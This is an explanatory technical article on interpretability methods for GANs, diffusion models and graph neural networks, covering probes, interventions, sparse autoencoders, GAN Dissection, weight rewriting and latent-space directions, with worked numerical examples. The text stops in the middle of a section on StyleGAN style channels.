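# Interpretability methods for diffusion models, generative adversarial networks and graph neural networks

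## What are these three kinds of model, and what does inspecting one involve?

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that studies what the numbers inside a neural network represent and how they produce its output. Most current work concerns transformers, the architecture behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), focuses mainly on transformers and lists transfer to other architectures among the open problems. Three other kinds of model have their own interpretability literature. Generative adversarial networks (GANs) make an image in a single pass. Diffusion models make images, video and, more recently, text by removing noise step by step. Graph neural networks (GNNs) compute over linked items, such as the atoms of a molecule or the junctions of a road map.

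A neural network is a stack of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using weights set during training, and outputs another list. The numbers a layer outputs for a given input are its activations, and each slot in the list is a unit. In an image network, a unit is usually a whole channel, with one value for each position in the picture. Developers choose the architecture and the training objective, but nobody decides in advance what a unit will represent. Training then adjusts the weights in many small steps to reduce a measured error. A developer learns little about the computation inside the trained network by testing its outputs. Two networks can give the same answers on every test but compute them differently, and one of them may fail on unfamiliar input. Barez and colleagues give this as one reason for looking inside.

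### Generative adversarial networks

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced a method that trains two networks together. The generator $G$ takes a latent code $z$, a vector of random numbers, and turns it into an image $G(z)$. The discriminator $D$ takes an image $x$ and puts out one number, an estimate of the probability that the image came from the training data rather than from the generator. Training moves the two networks in opposite directions on a single quantity:

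$$\min_G \max_D V(D,G) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z\sim p_z}[\log(1-D(G(z)))]$$

The first term is high when $D$ gives real images a high probability, and the second is high when $D$ gives generated images a low one. Discriminator updates raise the sum, while generator updates lower it through the second term, the only one the generator affects. The two kinds of update alternate, and the original experiments used one of each at a time. Early in training, when generated images are easy to tell from real ones, the second term gives the generator almost no gradient, so Goodfellow and colleagues recommend training the generator to raise $\log D(G(z))$ instead. The generator never receives a training image, so it learns about real images only through the discriminator's gradients.

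For any fixed generator, the best possible discriminator outputs $p_{\text{data}}(x)/(p_{\text{data}}(x)+p_g(x))$, where $p_g$ is the distribution of generated images. An image three times as common in the data as in the generator's output would get 0.75. If the generator matched the data exactly, the best discriminator would output ½ for every image. The proof that training reaches this point assumes networks of unlimited capacity, so it doesn't guarantee that real GANs will reach it. Training can fail, for example, when many different latent codes produce the same image.

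After training, a GAN needs only its generator to make an image. This makes inspection easier, because a given latent code produces exactly one set of activations at each layer, and anyone who changes a unit can immediately recompute the image. However, a GAN has no explicit formula for the probability of a given image. The coordinates of the latent code also have no assigned meaning, because the generator is trained only to turn random codes into convincing images.

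### Diffusion models

Diffusion models learn from a humbler task, which is to estimate the noise in a spoiled picture. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, set it up as follows. Take a training picture $x_0$ and a field of random Gaussian noise $\epsilon$ of the same size, and mix them:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

The index $t$ runs from 1 to $T$ and sets how noisy the mixture is. The number $\bar\alpha_t$ is the product of $1-\beta_s$ for every $s$ up to $t$, where each $\beta_s$ is a small amount of noise. Ho and colleagues used $T = 1000$, with $\beta_s$ rising evenly from 0.0001 to 0.02. On that schedule, the picture has a weight of about 0.28 at $t = 500$, and the noise has a weight of 0.96. At $t = 1000$ the picture's weight is about 0.006, so practically none of it remains.

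The network, or denoiser, receives the mixture and the value of $t$ and puts out an estimate $\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)$ of the noise. Training minimises the squared error of that estimate:

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{t,x_0,\epsilon}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\rVert^2\,\right]$$

Each training step samples a picture, a random $t$ and fresh noise, mixes the picture with an amount of noise set by $t$, and slightly adjusts the network's weights. The full derivation weights the loss differently at each noise level. Ho and colleagues dropped this weighting, which shifts the emphasis of training from nearly clean pictures to noisier, harder ones.

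To generate, the procedure runs the other way. It starts from pure noise $x_T$ and applies the denoiser for $t = T, \dots, 1$:

$$x_{t-1} = \frac{x_t - c_t\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)}{\sqrt{1-\beta_t}} + \sigma_t z, \qquad c_t = \frac{\beta_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}$$

Each denoising step subtracts a small fraction $c_t$ of the estimated noise, rescales the result and, except in the last step, adds a little new noise $z$, scaled by $\sigma_t$. The denoiser has the same weights at every step, and only its inputs, the current picture and $t$, change.

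An estimate of the noise is also, indirectly, an estimate of the finished picture. *Tackling the Generative Learning Trilemma with Denoising Diffusion GANs* (2021) spells out the rearrangement:

$$\hat{x}_0 = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}\left(x_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\right)$$

So an inspector can stop at any step and compute what the output would be if the current noise estimate were right. This predicted output can be unreliable because dividing by $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$ can magnify errors in the noise estimate. On the schedule above, an error in the estimate becomes about 3.4 times larger in the predicted output at $t = 500$ and more than 150 times larger at $t = 1000$.

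Diffusion models are awkward to inspect because they run the same network many times to make one image. A denoiser layer produces a set of activations at every step, whereas a GAN layer produces only one set per image. Yeung, Poduval and colleagues (2026) describe the denoiser's series of activations as a trajectory in *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models*. They run the image model Stable Diffusion 1.5 for 50 steps. Such models commonly evaluate the denoiser twice per step, once with the user's prompt and once without, and combine the two estimates to strengthen the prompt's effect. That makes 100 passes through the network for one image, and a unit may play a different part in the first pass than in the last.

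These formulas don't specify what sort of network the denoiser is. Ho and colleagues used a U-Net, a convolutional network that shrinks the picture to a coarse grid and then enlarges it again. Image models up to about 2023, including Stable Diffusion 1.5 and its successor SDXL, used modified U-Nets, according to *oboro* (2025), which describes a later image generator. *Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers* (2022) had already replaced the U-Net with a transformer and found that the U-Net's built-in assumptions about images were not crucial to performance.

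A transformer processes its input as a sequence of vectors called tokens. Its central operation, attention, updates each token using a weighted mixture of the others. In a diffusion transformer, a separate network first compresses the image, and each token is one patch of the compressed version. The prompt can enter by cross-attention, in which image tokens are updated with information from text tokens. *Scaling Diffusion Transformers Efficiently via μP* (2025) describes a variant in which text and image have separate weights but are combined in a joint attention operation. The textbook *Generative Models* (2026) lists diffusion transformers among the dominant families of generative model and gives OpenAI's Sora and Stable Diffusion 3 as systems built on them.

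Diffusion is a way of training and sampling, a transformer is a kind of network, and many models are both. It is therefore a mistake to label diffusion models "non-transformer", as people often do. Even the 2020 U-Net had some attention layers. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) notes that DiffusionGemma, a language model that generates text by diffusion, is mostly a standard transformer.

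The choice of denoiser affects how a diffusion model can be inspected. In a U-Net, the activations form grids that change size from layer to layer, so a unit is something like a small map of the picture. In a transformer, each token has one running vector, and every layer reads from it and adds its result back. Much of the interpretability toolkit for language models is built for this layout, so it carries over more easily to diffusion transformers than to U-Nets.

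### Graph neural networks

A graph is a set of nodes with edges joining some of them. Each node comes with input data, its node attributes: for an atom, the element it belongs to, say. A GNN turns the attributes into one vector per node and then runs several rounds of message passing, in which every node updates its vector from those of its neighbours. Tanis, Giannella and colleagues (2024), in *Introduction to Graph Neural Networks for Machine Learning Engineers*, give a general rule for one round, which can be written in two stages. The node first merges the messages from its neighbours, and then combines the result with its own vector:

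$$m_i = \underset{j \in N(i)}{\text{MERGE}}\; M(h_i, h_j), \qquad h_i' = U\big(\text{JOIN}(h_i, m_i)\big)$$

Here $h_i$ is the vector of node $i$ before the round, $h_i'$ is its vector afterwards, and $N(i)$ is the set of its neighbours. The message $M(h_i, h_j)$ depends on the vectors of both nodes. MERGE combines all incoming messages into one vector $m_i$. The neighbours of a node, unlike the pixels around a pixel, have no natural order, so MERGE must be an operation that gives the same result in any order, such as a sum, mean or maximum. JOIN then combines $m_i$ with the node's own vector by adding or concatenating them, and $U$ is a small trained layer.

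A simple example has four nodes in a row, A–B–C–D. Each node holds a single number, and each message is the sender's number. MERGE and JOIN are both addition, and $U$ changes nothing. The new value of a node is then its old value plus those of its neighbours.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| After round 1 | 3 | 3 | 7 | 5 |
| After round 2 | 6 | 13 | 15 | 12 |

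In round 1, C becomes 0 + 2 + 5 = 7. In round 2, B becomes 3 + 3 + 7 = 13. D's starting value of 5 has now reached B through C, but it has not reached A. If D had started at 50, B would have ended at 58 and A would still have ended at 6. In general, $K$ rounds let a node take in information from at most $K$ edges away.

The next step depends on the task. To classify a node, the network applies a final trained layer to that node's vector. To predict whether two nodes share an edge, it can take the inner product of their vectors. To classify a whole graph, such as a molecule, it can sum all the node vectors (here 46) and classify the total.

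The main types of GNN differ in how they compute messages between nodes. Convolutional GNNs multiply each neighbour's contribution by a fixed weight that usually depends only on the shape of the graph, while attentional ones compute the weight from the two nodes' vectors. In the most general type, a trained function of both vectors produces the whole message. The label "non-transformer" does not quite fit GNNs either, because attention over neighbours is close to what a transformer does, and Tanis and colleagues describe transformer-based graph models as an increasingly active direction.

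### Probes and attribution

Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, sort the methods for studying these internals by whether the researcher only observes the network or also changes something in it. Observation usually takes less effort and comes first.

A probe is a small model that predicts some chosen property from a layer's activations. Suppose a researcher wants to find out whether a layer in a denoiser carries information about whether the finished picture will contain a dog. She generates a few thousand pictures, labels each one, records the layer's activations $h$ at one denoising step, and fits a simple predictor

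$$\hat{y} = g(W h + b)$$

where $W$ and $b$ are the probe's own weights and $g$ turns the result into a probability. If the probe does well on pictures it was not fitted to, the information is present in that layer in a form that a weighted sum can pick out.

A probe's success doesn't show that the network uses the information. The information may have no effect on later layers, or the probe may be detecting something that often appears with dogs, such as grass. A large, flexible probe can also compute the property from other information in the activations, which is why Barez and colleagues advise using the simplest probe that works.

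They also recommend two controls. One fits the same probe to random labels and subtracts its accuracy from the real probe's, to show how much of the score comes from the probe's own capacity. The other fits the probe to the activations of an untrained network with random weights, because activations carry plenty of information about the input even before any learning. Only what a probe finds beyond this untrained baseline is evidence about training. In the four-node example, start every node at 1. After one round the nodes hold 2, 3, 3 and 2, each one more than its number of neighbours. A probe for the number of neighbours would score perfectly on this layer, although nothing in it has been learned.

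A failed probe is weak evidence too. After round 1 in the table, A and B both hold 3, so no probe of that layer could tell them apart. After round 2 they hold 6 and 13, because the difference between them also lies in the edges, which the probe did not take as input.

Attribution assigns credit for an output to parts of the input (pixels, prompt words, the edges of a graph), to components inside the network, or to training examples. A common method for inputs takes the gradient of the output with respect to each pixel, meaning how much the output would change if that pixel changed slightly, and displays the result as a heat map. The map shows where the output is sensitive, but not how the network processes those pixels. Barez and colleagues warn that different attribution methods can disagree about the same prediction, and that some give much the same map after the network's weights have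 changed. A heat map can look sensible and still be unfaithful, meaning that it does not reflect what the network computed.

### Interventions

A researcher can test whether a component matters by changing it and running the network again, which gives a kind of evidence that observing the intact network can't. She might set a unit to zero (ablation), copy in the activations from a run on another input (patching), or add a chosen direction to the activations (steering). If we cut the edge between C and D in the four-node graph and repeat both rounds, B ends on 8 instead of 13, while A stays on 6. The edge therefore contributed 5 to B's result and nothing to A's.

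Interventions can follow up on a probe. If a linear probe has found a direction $w$ in the activations that predicts dogs, the researcher can subtract the part of the activation that lies along it,

$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h^\top w}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w$$

and check whether the dogs disappear. If they do, and little else changes, the network was using the direction, and what began as a correlation now has causal support. If the dogs stay, the result is ambiguous, since the network may hold the same information in a second place. Removal can be untidy as well and damage other information that happens to overlap with $w$. Patching asks the opposite question, whether putting the information in is enough to bring the dog about.

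In a diffusion model, the researcher must also choose when to intervene. Each denoising step takes the previous step's output as its input, so a change at step 5 alters everything that follows. By step 45, few steps remain for the same change to affect.

People sometimes overinterpret a successful intervention, which shows only that changing a particular component changes a particular output. Barez and colleagues stress that this is a much weaker claim than having identified the mechanism, because other components may contribute just as much.

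### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

A single unit often responds to several unrelated things, in which case researchers call it polysemantic. This makes models harder to inspect, so interpretability work looks for features, which are directions in activation space (particular combinations of units) that stand for something recognisable. Elsewhere in machine learning, including graph research, "features" often means the input data instead.

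A leading explanation for polysemantic units is superposition, the storage of more features than a layer has dimensions. For example, a layer with two units can store three features along directions 120 degrees apart. When only the first feature is active, at strength 1, measuring the activation along the three directions gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Setting negative readings to zero correctly leaves only the first feature. When two features are active at strength 1, each reads 0.5. When all three are active at that strength, they cancel and every reading is zero. The layer can therefore represent three features as long as few are active together, but its first unit responds to all three. Superposition remains a hypothesis for large networks, and Barez and colleagues cite work in which polysemantic units arose even though there were enough units for each feature to have its own.

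A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to undo the packing. It is a separate, small network, fitted to the recorded activations of one layer. An encoder turns an activation vector $h$ into a much longer list of feature strengths $z$, and a decoder rebuilds $h$ from them:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{in}}h + b_{\text{in}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{out}}z + b_{\text{out}}$$

The function $\sigma$ sets negative values to zero. Each column of $W_{\text{out}}$ is the direction of one feature, and together the columns form a dictionary. For a layer with 1,000 units the dictionary might have 8,000 entries. With so many to choose from, rebuilding $h$ would be trivial, so the training objective adds a penalty on the total strength of the active features:

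$$\lVert h-\hat{h}\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert z\rVert_1$$

A larger $\lambda$ leaves fewer features active. Penalising the number of active features would be more direct, but gradient descent can't minimise a count, because its gradient is zero almost everywhere. SAE designers also tend to fix the length of the decoder's columns. Otherwise training could lower the penalty by halving every strength and doubling every column, without reducing the number of active features.

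As a side effect, the penalty shrinks the strengths of features that are present. Many recent SAEs instead keep the $k$ largest strengths and set the others to zero. A looser version applies the limit to a whole batch of inputs, so a complicated input can use more features than a plain one. Yeung and colleagues used this version for Stable Diffusion, with a dictionary of 3,840 features and an average of 50 active at a time.

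The SAE's features come without labels, so researchers guess a name for each one by looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly. Training rewards the SAE for reconstructing activations, which doesn't guarantee that the original network uses the same directions, so a named feature needs the same causal test as a probe's direction. When several features pass such tests and also influence one another, researchers call them a circuit, meaning a connected set of components or features that together carry out an identifiable computation. Transcoders, which are related to SAEs, help trace those connections. Nearly everything described here requires white-box access, meaning access to the network's weights and activations as well as its inputs and outputs.

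## Which units of a generative adversarial network produce which objects?

In *GAN Dissection* (2018), Bau, Zhu and colleagues asked whether a GAN that generates images of churches contains anything corresponding to a tree, or only patterns of pixels. They presented their work as the first systematic analysis of GANs' internal representations. The models they studied are now old, and later researchers have replaced parts of the method.

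Most of the models were Progressive GANs, which add new blocks of layers to both networks as training proceeds (De Mitri, Wang and Huber, *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data*, 2025). Each model learned from photographs of one kind of scene, such as kitchens, living rooms or churches. Many of the experiments concern the fourth layer, which has 512 units, each an 8 × 8 map of values.

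### Matching units to objects

The method starts by generating a sample of images and recording the layer's activations for each one. It enlarges a unit's small map to the size of the image and marks every position where the value exceeds a threshold. A second network, the segmenter, labels the pixels of the finished image by object, which gives a map of where the trees are. The score for unit $u$ and object $c$ is the overlap of the two maps, called intersection over union:

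$$\text{IoU}_{u,c} = \frac{\mathbb{E}_z\,|A_u \cap S_c|}{\mathbb{E}_z\,|A_u \cup S_c|}$$

Here $A_u$ is the set of positions where the unit exceeds its threshold, $S_c$ is the set of positions labelled $c$, and the averages run over many latent codes $z$. Suppose a unit exceeds its threshold at 40 positions, a tree covers 50, and 30 positions belong to both. Together they cover 40 + 50 − 30 = 60 positions, so the score is 30/60, or 0.5. The method labels each unit with its highest-scoring object. It uses other images to choose a separate threshold for each unit and object, picking the one that makes $A_u$ most informative about the object.

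Real scores were lower than 0.5. One unit in a dining-room model scored 0.34 for tables, and the tables it matched differed in colour, material and viewpoint. A sofa unit in a living-room model scored 0.29. Bau and colleagues counted any match above 0.05 if the two maps also agreed on more than 75% of pixels. A unit can meet both thresholds for a large object by chance. If the example above used a 20 × 20 grid, a unit that lit up 40 cells at random would overlap the tree on 5 of them on average. It would pass with a score of 0.06 and agreement with the tree map on 80% of cells.

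The automatic labels are mostly right where people also see a clear object. For all 512 units in the fourth layer of a living-room model, online workers looked at the images that activated the unit most strongly and described the highlighted patches in a word or two. At least half the workers' labels agreed on one word for 201 units (39%), but there was no such agreement for the other 61%. The segmenter gave a confident label to 154 of the 201 units, and most raters judged that label accurate in 149 cases.

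Some of the disagreements show that people can mislabel a unit when they see only its strongest examples. In one case, the workers saw only the top 20 images and called a unit "sofa", but the automatic method, which used 1,000 images, found that the unit responded mostly to ceilings.

The method can only find concepts that the segmenter can label. The segmenter covered 336 object classes, 29 parts of large objects and 25 materials, and Bau and colleagues added the top, bottom, left and right halves of each object. One unit responded consistently to white bars at the top and bottom of the picture, but the segmenter had no label for them. The segmenter also makes mistakes on unrealistic images. It detected "sky", "ground" and "building" in bedrooms generated by an older GAN, and the researchers had to exclude the units associated with the least realistic images to remove these labels.

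Object units were concentrated in the middle layers of the generator. In a living-room model with 14 internal layers, only two units in the first layer matched anything, and both matched the ceiling most closely. Layers 4 to 7 had many units for objects and their parts, while units from layer 10 onwards matched materials, edges and colours. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, used a slightly different matching rule and found the peak at layer 5 of a kitchen model, where 19 units matched whole objects, 41 matched parts, one matched a material and six matched colours. In an image classifier, object units were most common in the last convolutional layer, which makes sense because a classifier takes pixels as input, whereas a generator produces them as output.

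### Switching units off and on

A unit that overlaps with trees might accompany them without helping to produce them. The second stage of *GAN Dissection* tests this by changing a set of units $U$. Ablation sets them to zero, giving an image $x_a$. Insertion sets them to a high fixed value, giving an image $x_i$. The value is each unit's average activation at places where the object normally appears. The segmenter then measures how much of the object each version contains, and the difference is the average causal effect:

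$$\delta_{U\to c} = \mathbb{E}[s_c(x_i)] - \mathbb{E}[s_c(x_a)]$$

Here $s_c$ indicates whether the object is present at a tested location. Bau and colleagues also divide the difference between insertion and ablation by the object's usual frequency, so that rare and common objects are comparable. If trees filled 30% of locations after insertion, 4% after ablation and 10% normally, the effect would be (0.30 − 0.04)/0.10 = 2.6.

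There are more than 10³⁵ ways to choose 20 units out of 512, too many to test. The researchers gave every unit an adjustable strength between 0 and 1 and used gradient descent to find strengths with a large causal effect, while penalising the overall size of the intervention. They then kept the 20 units with the highest strengths.

In a conference-room model, switching off 20 units removed most of the people, curtains or windows, depending on which units were chosen. Tables and chairs shrank or thinned out but rarely disappeared. Windows were easy to remove from conference rooms, but removing them from bedrooms was as hard as removing chairs from conference rooms. Bau and colleagues suggest that an object resists removal when the training scenes almost always contain it, so the generator never learned to leave it out. The limit of 20 units may also contribute, because some objects have far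 more units. The living-room model had 65 units for sofas in its fourth layer alone.

The 2020 follow-up measured a similar limit in a church model. Removing the 20 units that best matched trees cut tree pixels by only 53.3% over 10,000 images. Buildings stayed intact, and walls and windows appeared where the trees had hidden them. In the kitchen model, the activation of one window unit predicted with 78.2% accuracy whether the image would contain a large window. But the generator also drew large windows when that unit was inactive, so a search for a single window unit would miss part of how the network makes windows.

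Bau and colleagues also inserted doors by forcing 20 door units on at one location in a model that generates images of churches. When the location was on a building, a door often appeared, with a size, material and style that suited the building. This worked especially well where there was already a window, but it produced no door in the sky or on a tree. In *On the Units of GANs*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019) traced the change through the network and found that it grew in later layers, peaking at layer 12, and that its final effect was larger near buildings than near trees or sky.

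So the door units do not produce a door by themselves. Later layers combine their activations with information about the surroundings. The researchers did not determine how these layers suppress an unsuitable door. The failure to produce a door in the middle of the sky is also hard to interpret, because the generator would seldom produce strong door activations there on its own. The later layers may have learned that doors don't belong in the sky, or they may just respond weakly to an unfamiliar pattern, and the experiment does not show which.

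### Units that cause visible faults

Progressive GANs often made images with artifacts such as smears, holes or distorted textures. Bau and colleagues spent about ten minutes looking at the ten images that most strongly activated each unit, and flagged 20 of the 512 fourth-layer units as sources of artifacts. They then set those units to zero and measured the result with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is lower when the two are closer.

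Removing the flagged units lowered the FID from 43.16 to 27.14, while removing 20 random units left it at 43.17. People preferred the repaired image to the original in 72.4% of comparisons, compared with 49.9% for the random control. The test used images with high activations on the flagged units, so the gain applies to pictures prone to these faults, not to the generator's average output.

An automatic version scored each unit by the FID of the images that activated it most. Its 20 worst units included only 10 of the 20 that people had flagged. In *Automatic Correction of Internal Units in Generative Neural Networks*, Tousi, Jeong and colleagues (2021) found that such a score can be wrong, because the unit with the fifth-worst FID in a church model was active in natural-looking images. In hand-labelled images from Progressive GANs, they found artifacts in 17% of churches, 39% of faces and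 41% of bedrooms.

Their closer look also showed that one kind of artifact could involve several units, and that some units had no single recognisable role. Zeroing the 20 units on either automatic list did not remove a certain texture fault, but zeroing 15 units chosen by hand did. Zeroing more units made the stain fade but also damaged the trees and buildings. Tousi and colleagues got better results by weakening the suspect units across several early layers instead of zeroing them in one.

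In *An Unsupervised Way to Understand Artifact Generating Internal Units*, Jeong, Han and Choi (2021) used no human labels and looked for units whose activation was high only in a small region around the current latent code. Ablating these units raised a score for the realism of individual images in five of seven models and lowered it in the other two, which generated bedrooms and churches. They concluded that simple ablation may not be enough for severe artifacts.

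### Editing the weights

Ablation changes activations, so it has to be repeated every time the generator runs. In *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model*, Bau, Liu and colleagues (2020) changed the weights instead, so that every later image would follow a new rule. They tested this mainly on StyleGAN2, a newer generator design, which they edited to draw trees growing out of church towers.

They treat one layer's weight matrix $W$ as an associative memory, a store that returns a value $v$ when given a key $k$, by the multiplication $v = Wk$. The key is the list of activations arriving at one location, and similar places in different images, such as the tops of towers, tend to have similar keys. The value is a small patch of the layer's output, which determines the shapes drawn there. To replace domes with trees, the editor must give the dome's key $k_*$ a new value $v_*$ and disturb other keys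 as little as possible. The solution is

$$W_1 = W_0 + \Lambda d^\top, \qquad d = C^{-1}k_*$$

where $C$ is the sum of $kk^\top$ over the existing keys and $\Lambda$ is a vector that sets the size of the change. This is a rank-one update, meaning that every row of the matrix moves along the same direction $d$. The output for any key $k$ changes by $\Lambda$ times $d^\top k$, so a key at right angles to $d$ is unaffected.

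For example, suppose a memory has two keys, (1, 0) for domes and (0.6, 0.8) for windows. Moving the weights along the dome key would also give windows 60% of the change. The formula instead gives $d$ = (1, −0.75). Its dot product with the dome key is 1 and with the window key is 0.6 − 0.6 = 0, so only domes change. A real layer has many more keys than dimensions, so an edit can't preserve every old association exactly, and the formula minimises their total squared error. Because real layers also include non-linear operations, Bau and colleagues keep the direction $d$ and find $\Lambda$ by gradient descent.

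To edit the model, a user copies an object from one generated image, pastes it into another, and marks a few similar places where the change should apply. Replacing domes with spires changed 92% of dome pixels as intended, compared with 41% when the researchers retrained all the weights on the same examples. Retraining also altered much more of the rest of the picture. Turning domes into trees was harder, with 49% of dome pixels changed as intended. The edits reduced realism somewhat, since people judged images from the unedited model more realistic than the spire images in 63.8% of comparisons.

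Another test compared rewriting directly with ablation. The church model sometimes drew text resembling stock-photo watermarks, and the researchers counted it in 1,000 images.

| Change to the model | Watermarks in the middle | Watermarks at the bottom |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64 | 26 |
| 30 units set to zero | 0 | 6 |
| 60 units set to zero | 0 | 4 |
| Rank-one weight edit | 0 | 0 |

Setting 60 units to zero also distorted the churches, while the weight edit changed little besides the text. This fits the idea that the network represented the text as a combination of units, and that the individual units most correlated with the text only roughly approximated that combination.

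Rewriting could also change a relationship between objects. In a kitchen model, adding windows to a wall normally made reflections appear on shiny tables. Bau and colleagues used 15 pairs of scenes to find a rank-one edit that reversed this, so adding windows dimmed the reflections. This is stronger evidence of a learned rule than the missing doors in the sky, because the researchers located something in the weights that controls the relationship.

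### What later work changed

*Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules* (2021) adapted the editing method to image classifiers, and *CreativeGAN* (2021) used it to transfer unusual traits from one generated design to others. *Network Bending* mentions an adaptation of dissection for music generation.

The fixed vocabulary was one of the first parts to be replaced. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) introduced MILAN, which describes a unit in free text, so it can name things that no list of object classes includes. MILAN still depends on a collection of human descriptions of image regions, and *CoSy* (2024) points out that this limits its use on tasks beyond that collection.

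A better vocabulary doesn't help when a unit has no single role. Some GAN researchers turned to directions in the latent code, which can affect many units at once. Barez and colleagues describe sparse autoencoders as the modern approach to units with several meanings.

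## What do directions in a GAN's latent space control?

A direction in latent space is a list of numbers that can be added to the latent code of any image. If adding it makes every face look older, this suggests that the generator has a direction for age.

### StyleGAN's chain of codes

In a Progressive GAN, the random code enters only at the first layer. StyleGAN, the design used in most work on directions, converts the code into settings for every layer. *StyleSpace Analysis* (Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman, 2020) describes the stages of this conversion for a StyleGAN2 that makes 1024 × 1024 pixel images.

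| Space | Contents | Numbers per image |
|---|---|---|
| Z | The random code $z$, drawn from a Gaussian distribution | 512 |
| W | An intermediate code $w$, shared by all layers | 512 |
| W+ | A separate $w$ for each of the 18 layers | 9,216 |
| S | One style value for each channel | 9,088 |

A small mapping network turns $z$ into $w$. Each layer of the generator then computes its own style values from $w$ by a weighted sum, and each style value scales the weights for one channel. There are 6,048 style values for the layers that build the picture and 3,040 for the small layers that convert activations into colours. Researchers also use W+, which allows a different $w$ for each layer, to change some layers without changing the others. Ordinary generation doesn't use W+.

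*InterFaceGAN* (Shen, Yang and colleagues, 2020) finds that attributes are easier to separate in W than in Z. The paper's explanation is that the random codes in Z must follow a fixed Gaussian distribution, while the mapping network can arrange the intermediate codes in W to suit the training data.

### Boundaries between labelled faces

Shen and colleagues used labels to search for directions. They generated 500,000 faces and had a classifier score each one for pose, smile, age, gender and glasses. For each attribute, they took the codes of the 10,000 highest-scoring and 10,000 lowest-scoring faces. They fitted a linear support vector machine, which finds a flat boundary between two groups, to 70% of these codes. The direction $n$ at right angles to the boundary gives the edit $z' = z + \alpha n$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength.

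In a Progressive GAN, flat boundaries worked well for clear cases. Each boundary correctly classified more than 95% of the held-out extreme faces and more than 75% of the other 480,000 faces, many of which were ambiguous.

The edits were less clean. Moving along the age direction raised the classifier's age score by 0.50 on average, but it also raised the score for "male" by 0.35. Researchers call such directions entangled. Age and gender were also correlated in the training photographs, and a short calculation shows how the correlation gets into the directions. If two attributes have scores $n_1^\top z$ and $n_2^\top z$, and $z$ follows a standard Gaussian distribution, then

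$$\mathbb{E}[(n_1^\top z)(n_2^\top z)] = n_1^\top\,\mathbb{E}[zz^\top]\,n_2 = n_1^\top n_2$$

For directions of length 1, the correlation between the scores equals the cosine of the angle between the directions. So if the scores are linear and a generator reproduces correlated attributes, its directions for those attributes cannot be at right angles.

Shen and colleagues correct for this by subtracting from $n_1$ its component along $n_2$, which leaves $n_1 - (n_1^\top n_2)\,n_2$. Suppose the age direction is (1, 0) and the gender direction is (0.8, 0.6). The corrected direction is then (0.36, −0.48), and its dot product with the gender direction is 0.288 − 0.288 = 0. Moving along it leaves the gender score unchanged, but the same multiple $\alpha$ raises the age score only 36% as much as before.

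The correction worked in Z but could do little in StyleGAN's W space, where almost all the directions were already at right angles. Moving along the age direction in W still raised the age score by 0.54 and the glasses score by 0.20. If both scores were linear in $w$, a step at right angles to the glasses direction would leave the glasses score unchanged. The angle between two directions is therefore a poor guide to how entangled their edits are. Shen and colleagues suspect that linear boundaries are not very accurate in W. They also found that long steps could turn the face into a different person, which they attribute to the same linear assumption.

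### Principal components

Labels limit the search to attributes that someone has thought of and can classify. Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues (2020), in *GANSpace*, avoided them by using principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. For StyleGAN the procedure is short:

1. Draw a million random codes $z$ and compute $w$ for each.
2. Run PCA on the $w$ codes to get a matrix $V$, whose columns are directions at right angles, in order of variance.
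3. Edit an image with $w' = w + Vx$, where each entry of $x$ is a slider for one direction.
4. Move the sliders, look at the pictures and name the directions that seem to have a clear effect.

BigGAN, another large generator, has no intermediate code, so Härkönen and colleagues ran PCA on the activations of its first layer. They then used linear regression to find the direction in $z$ that best matched each component.

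The leading components differed from arbitrary directions. In a model that generates cats, fixing the first eight coordinates and randomising the other 504 kept the pose and camera angle roughly constant while the cat and background changed. Fixing eight random directions instead let almost everything change. In all the models, large changes in layout and viewpoint were confined to about the first 20 components.

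Individual components could still mix effects. The second component of a face model changed both head rotation and gender, but applying it to only the first three layers rotated the head with less change in gender. Shen and colleagues found a similar division between layers in StyleGAN. Their gender edit raised the gender score by 0.45 when applied to all 18 layers and by 0.44 when applied to only the third and fourth.

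Palaev, Lukmanov and Khan (2023), in *Exploring Semantic Variations in GAN Latent Spaces via Matrix Factorization*, replaced PCA with independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for components that vary independently and need not be at right angles. They report that ICA separated edits better than PCA on StyleGAN2. On a lighter GAN, they found only a slight gain in separation when they used more components. Their evidence for better separation is a set of example pictures.

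Their numerical test compared edited images with the originals using FID, the distance between sets of images introduced earlier. For moderate edits on StyleGAN2, the score was 25.26 with PCA, 25.48 with 20 independent components and 20.13 with 100. An edit that changed nothing would get a perfect score of 0, so the test can't show that edits are better separated.

Another reason for caution is that Härkönen and colleagues had found that the PCA coordinates of StyleGAN2's codes were already nearly independent, with distributions that looked close to Gaussian. ICA can't separate components that are exactly Gaussian, so it had little non-Gaussian structure to use. Statistical independence also doesn't guarantee visual separation, because changing a single coordinate can both turn the head and change the gender.

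### Single style channels

Wu and colleagues changed one style value at a time in S, the last of the three spaces. They first trained predictors of 31 facial attributes on the codes from each space. Disentanglement, the degree to which each coordinate is informative about only one attribute, rose from 0.31 in Z to 0.54 in W and 0.75 in S, on a scale up to 1. Completeness, the degree to which each attribute depends on only one coordinate, rose from 0.21 to 0.57 and 0.87.

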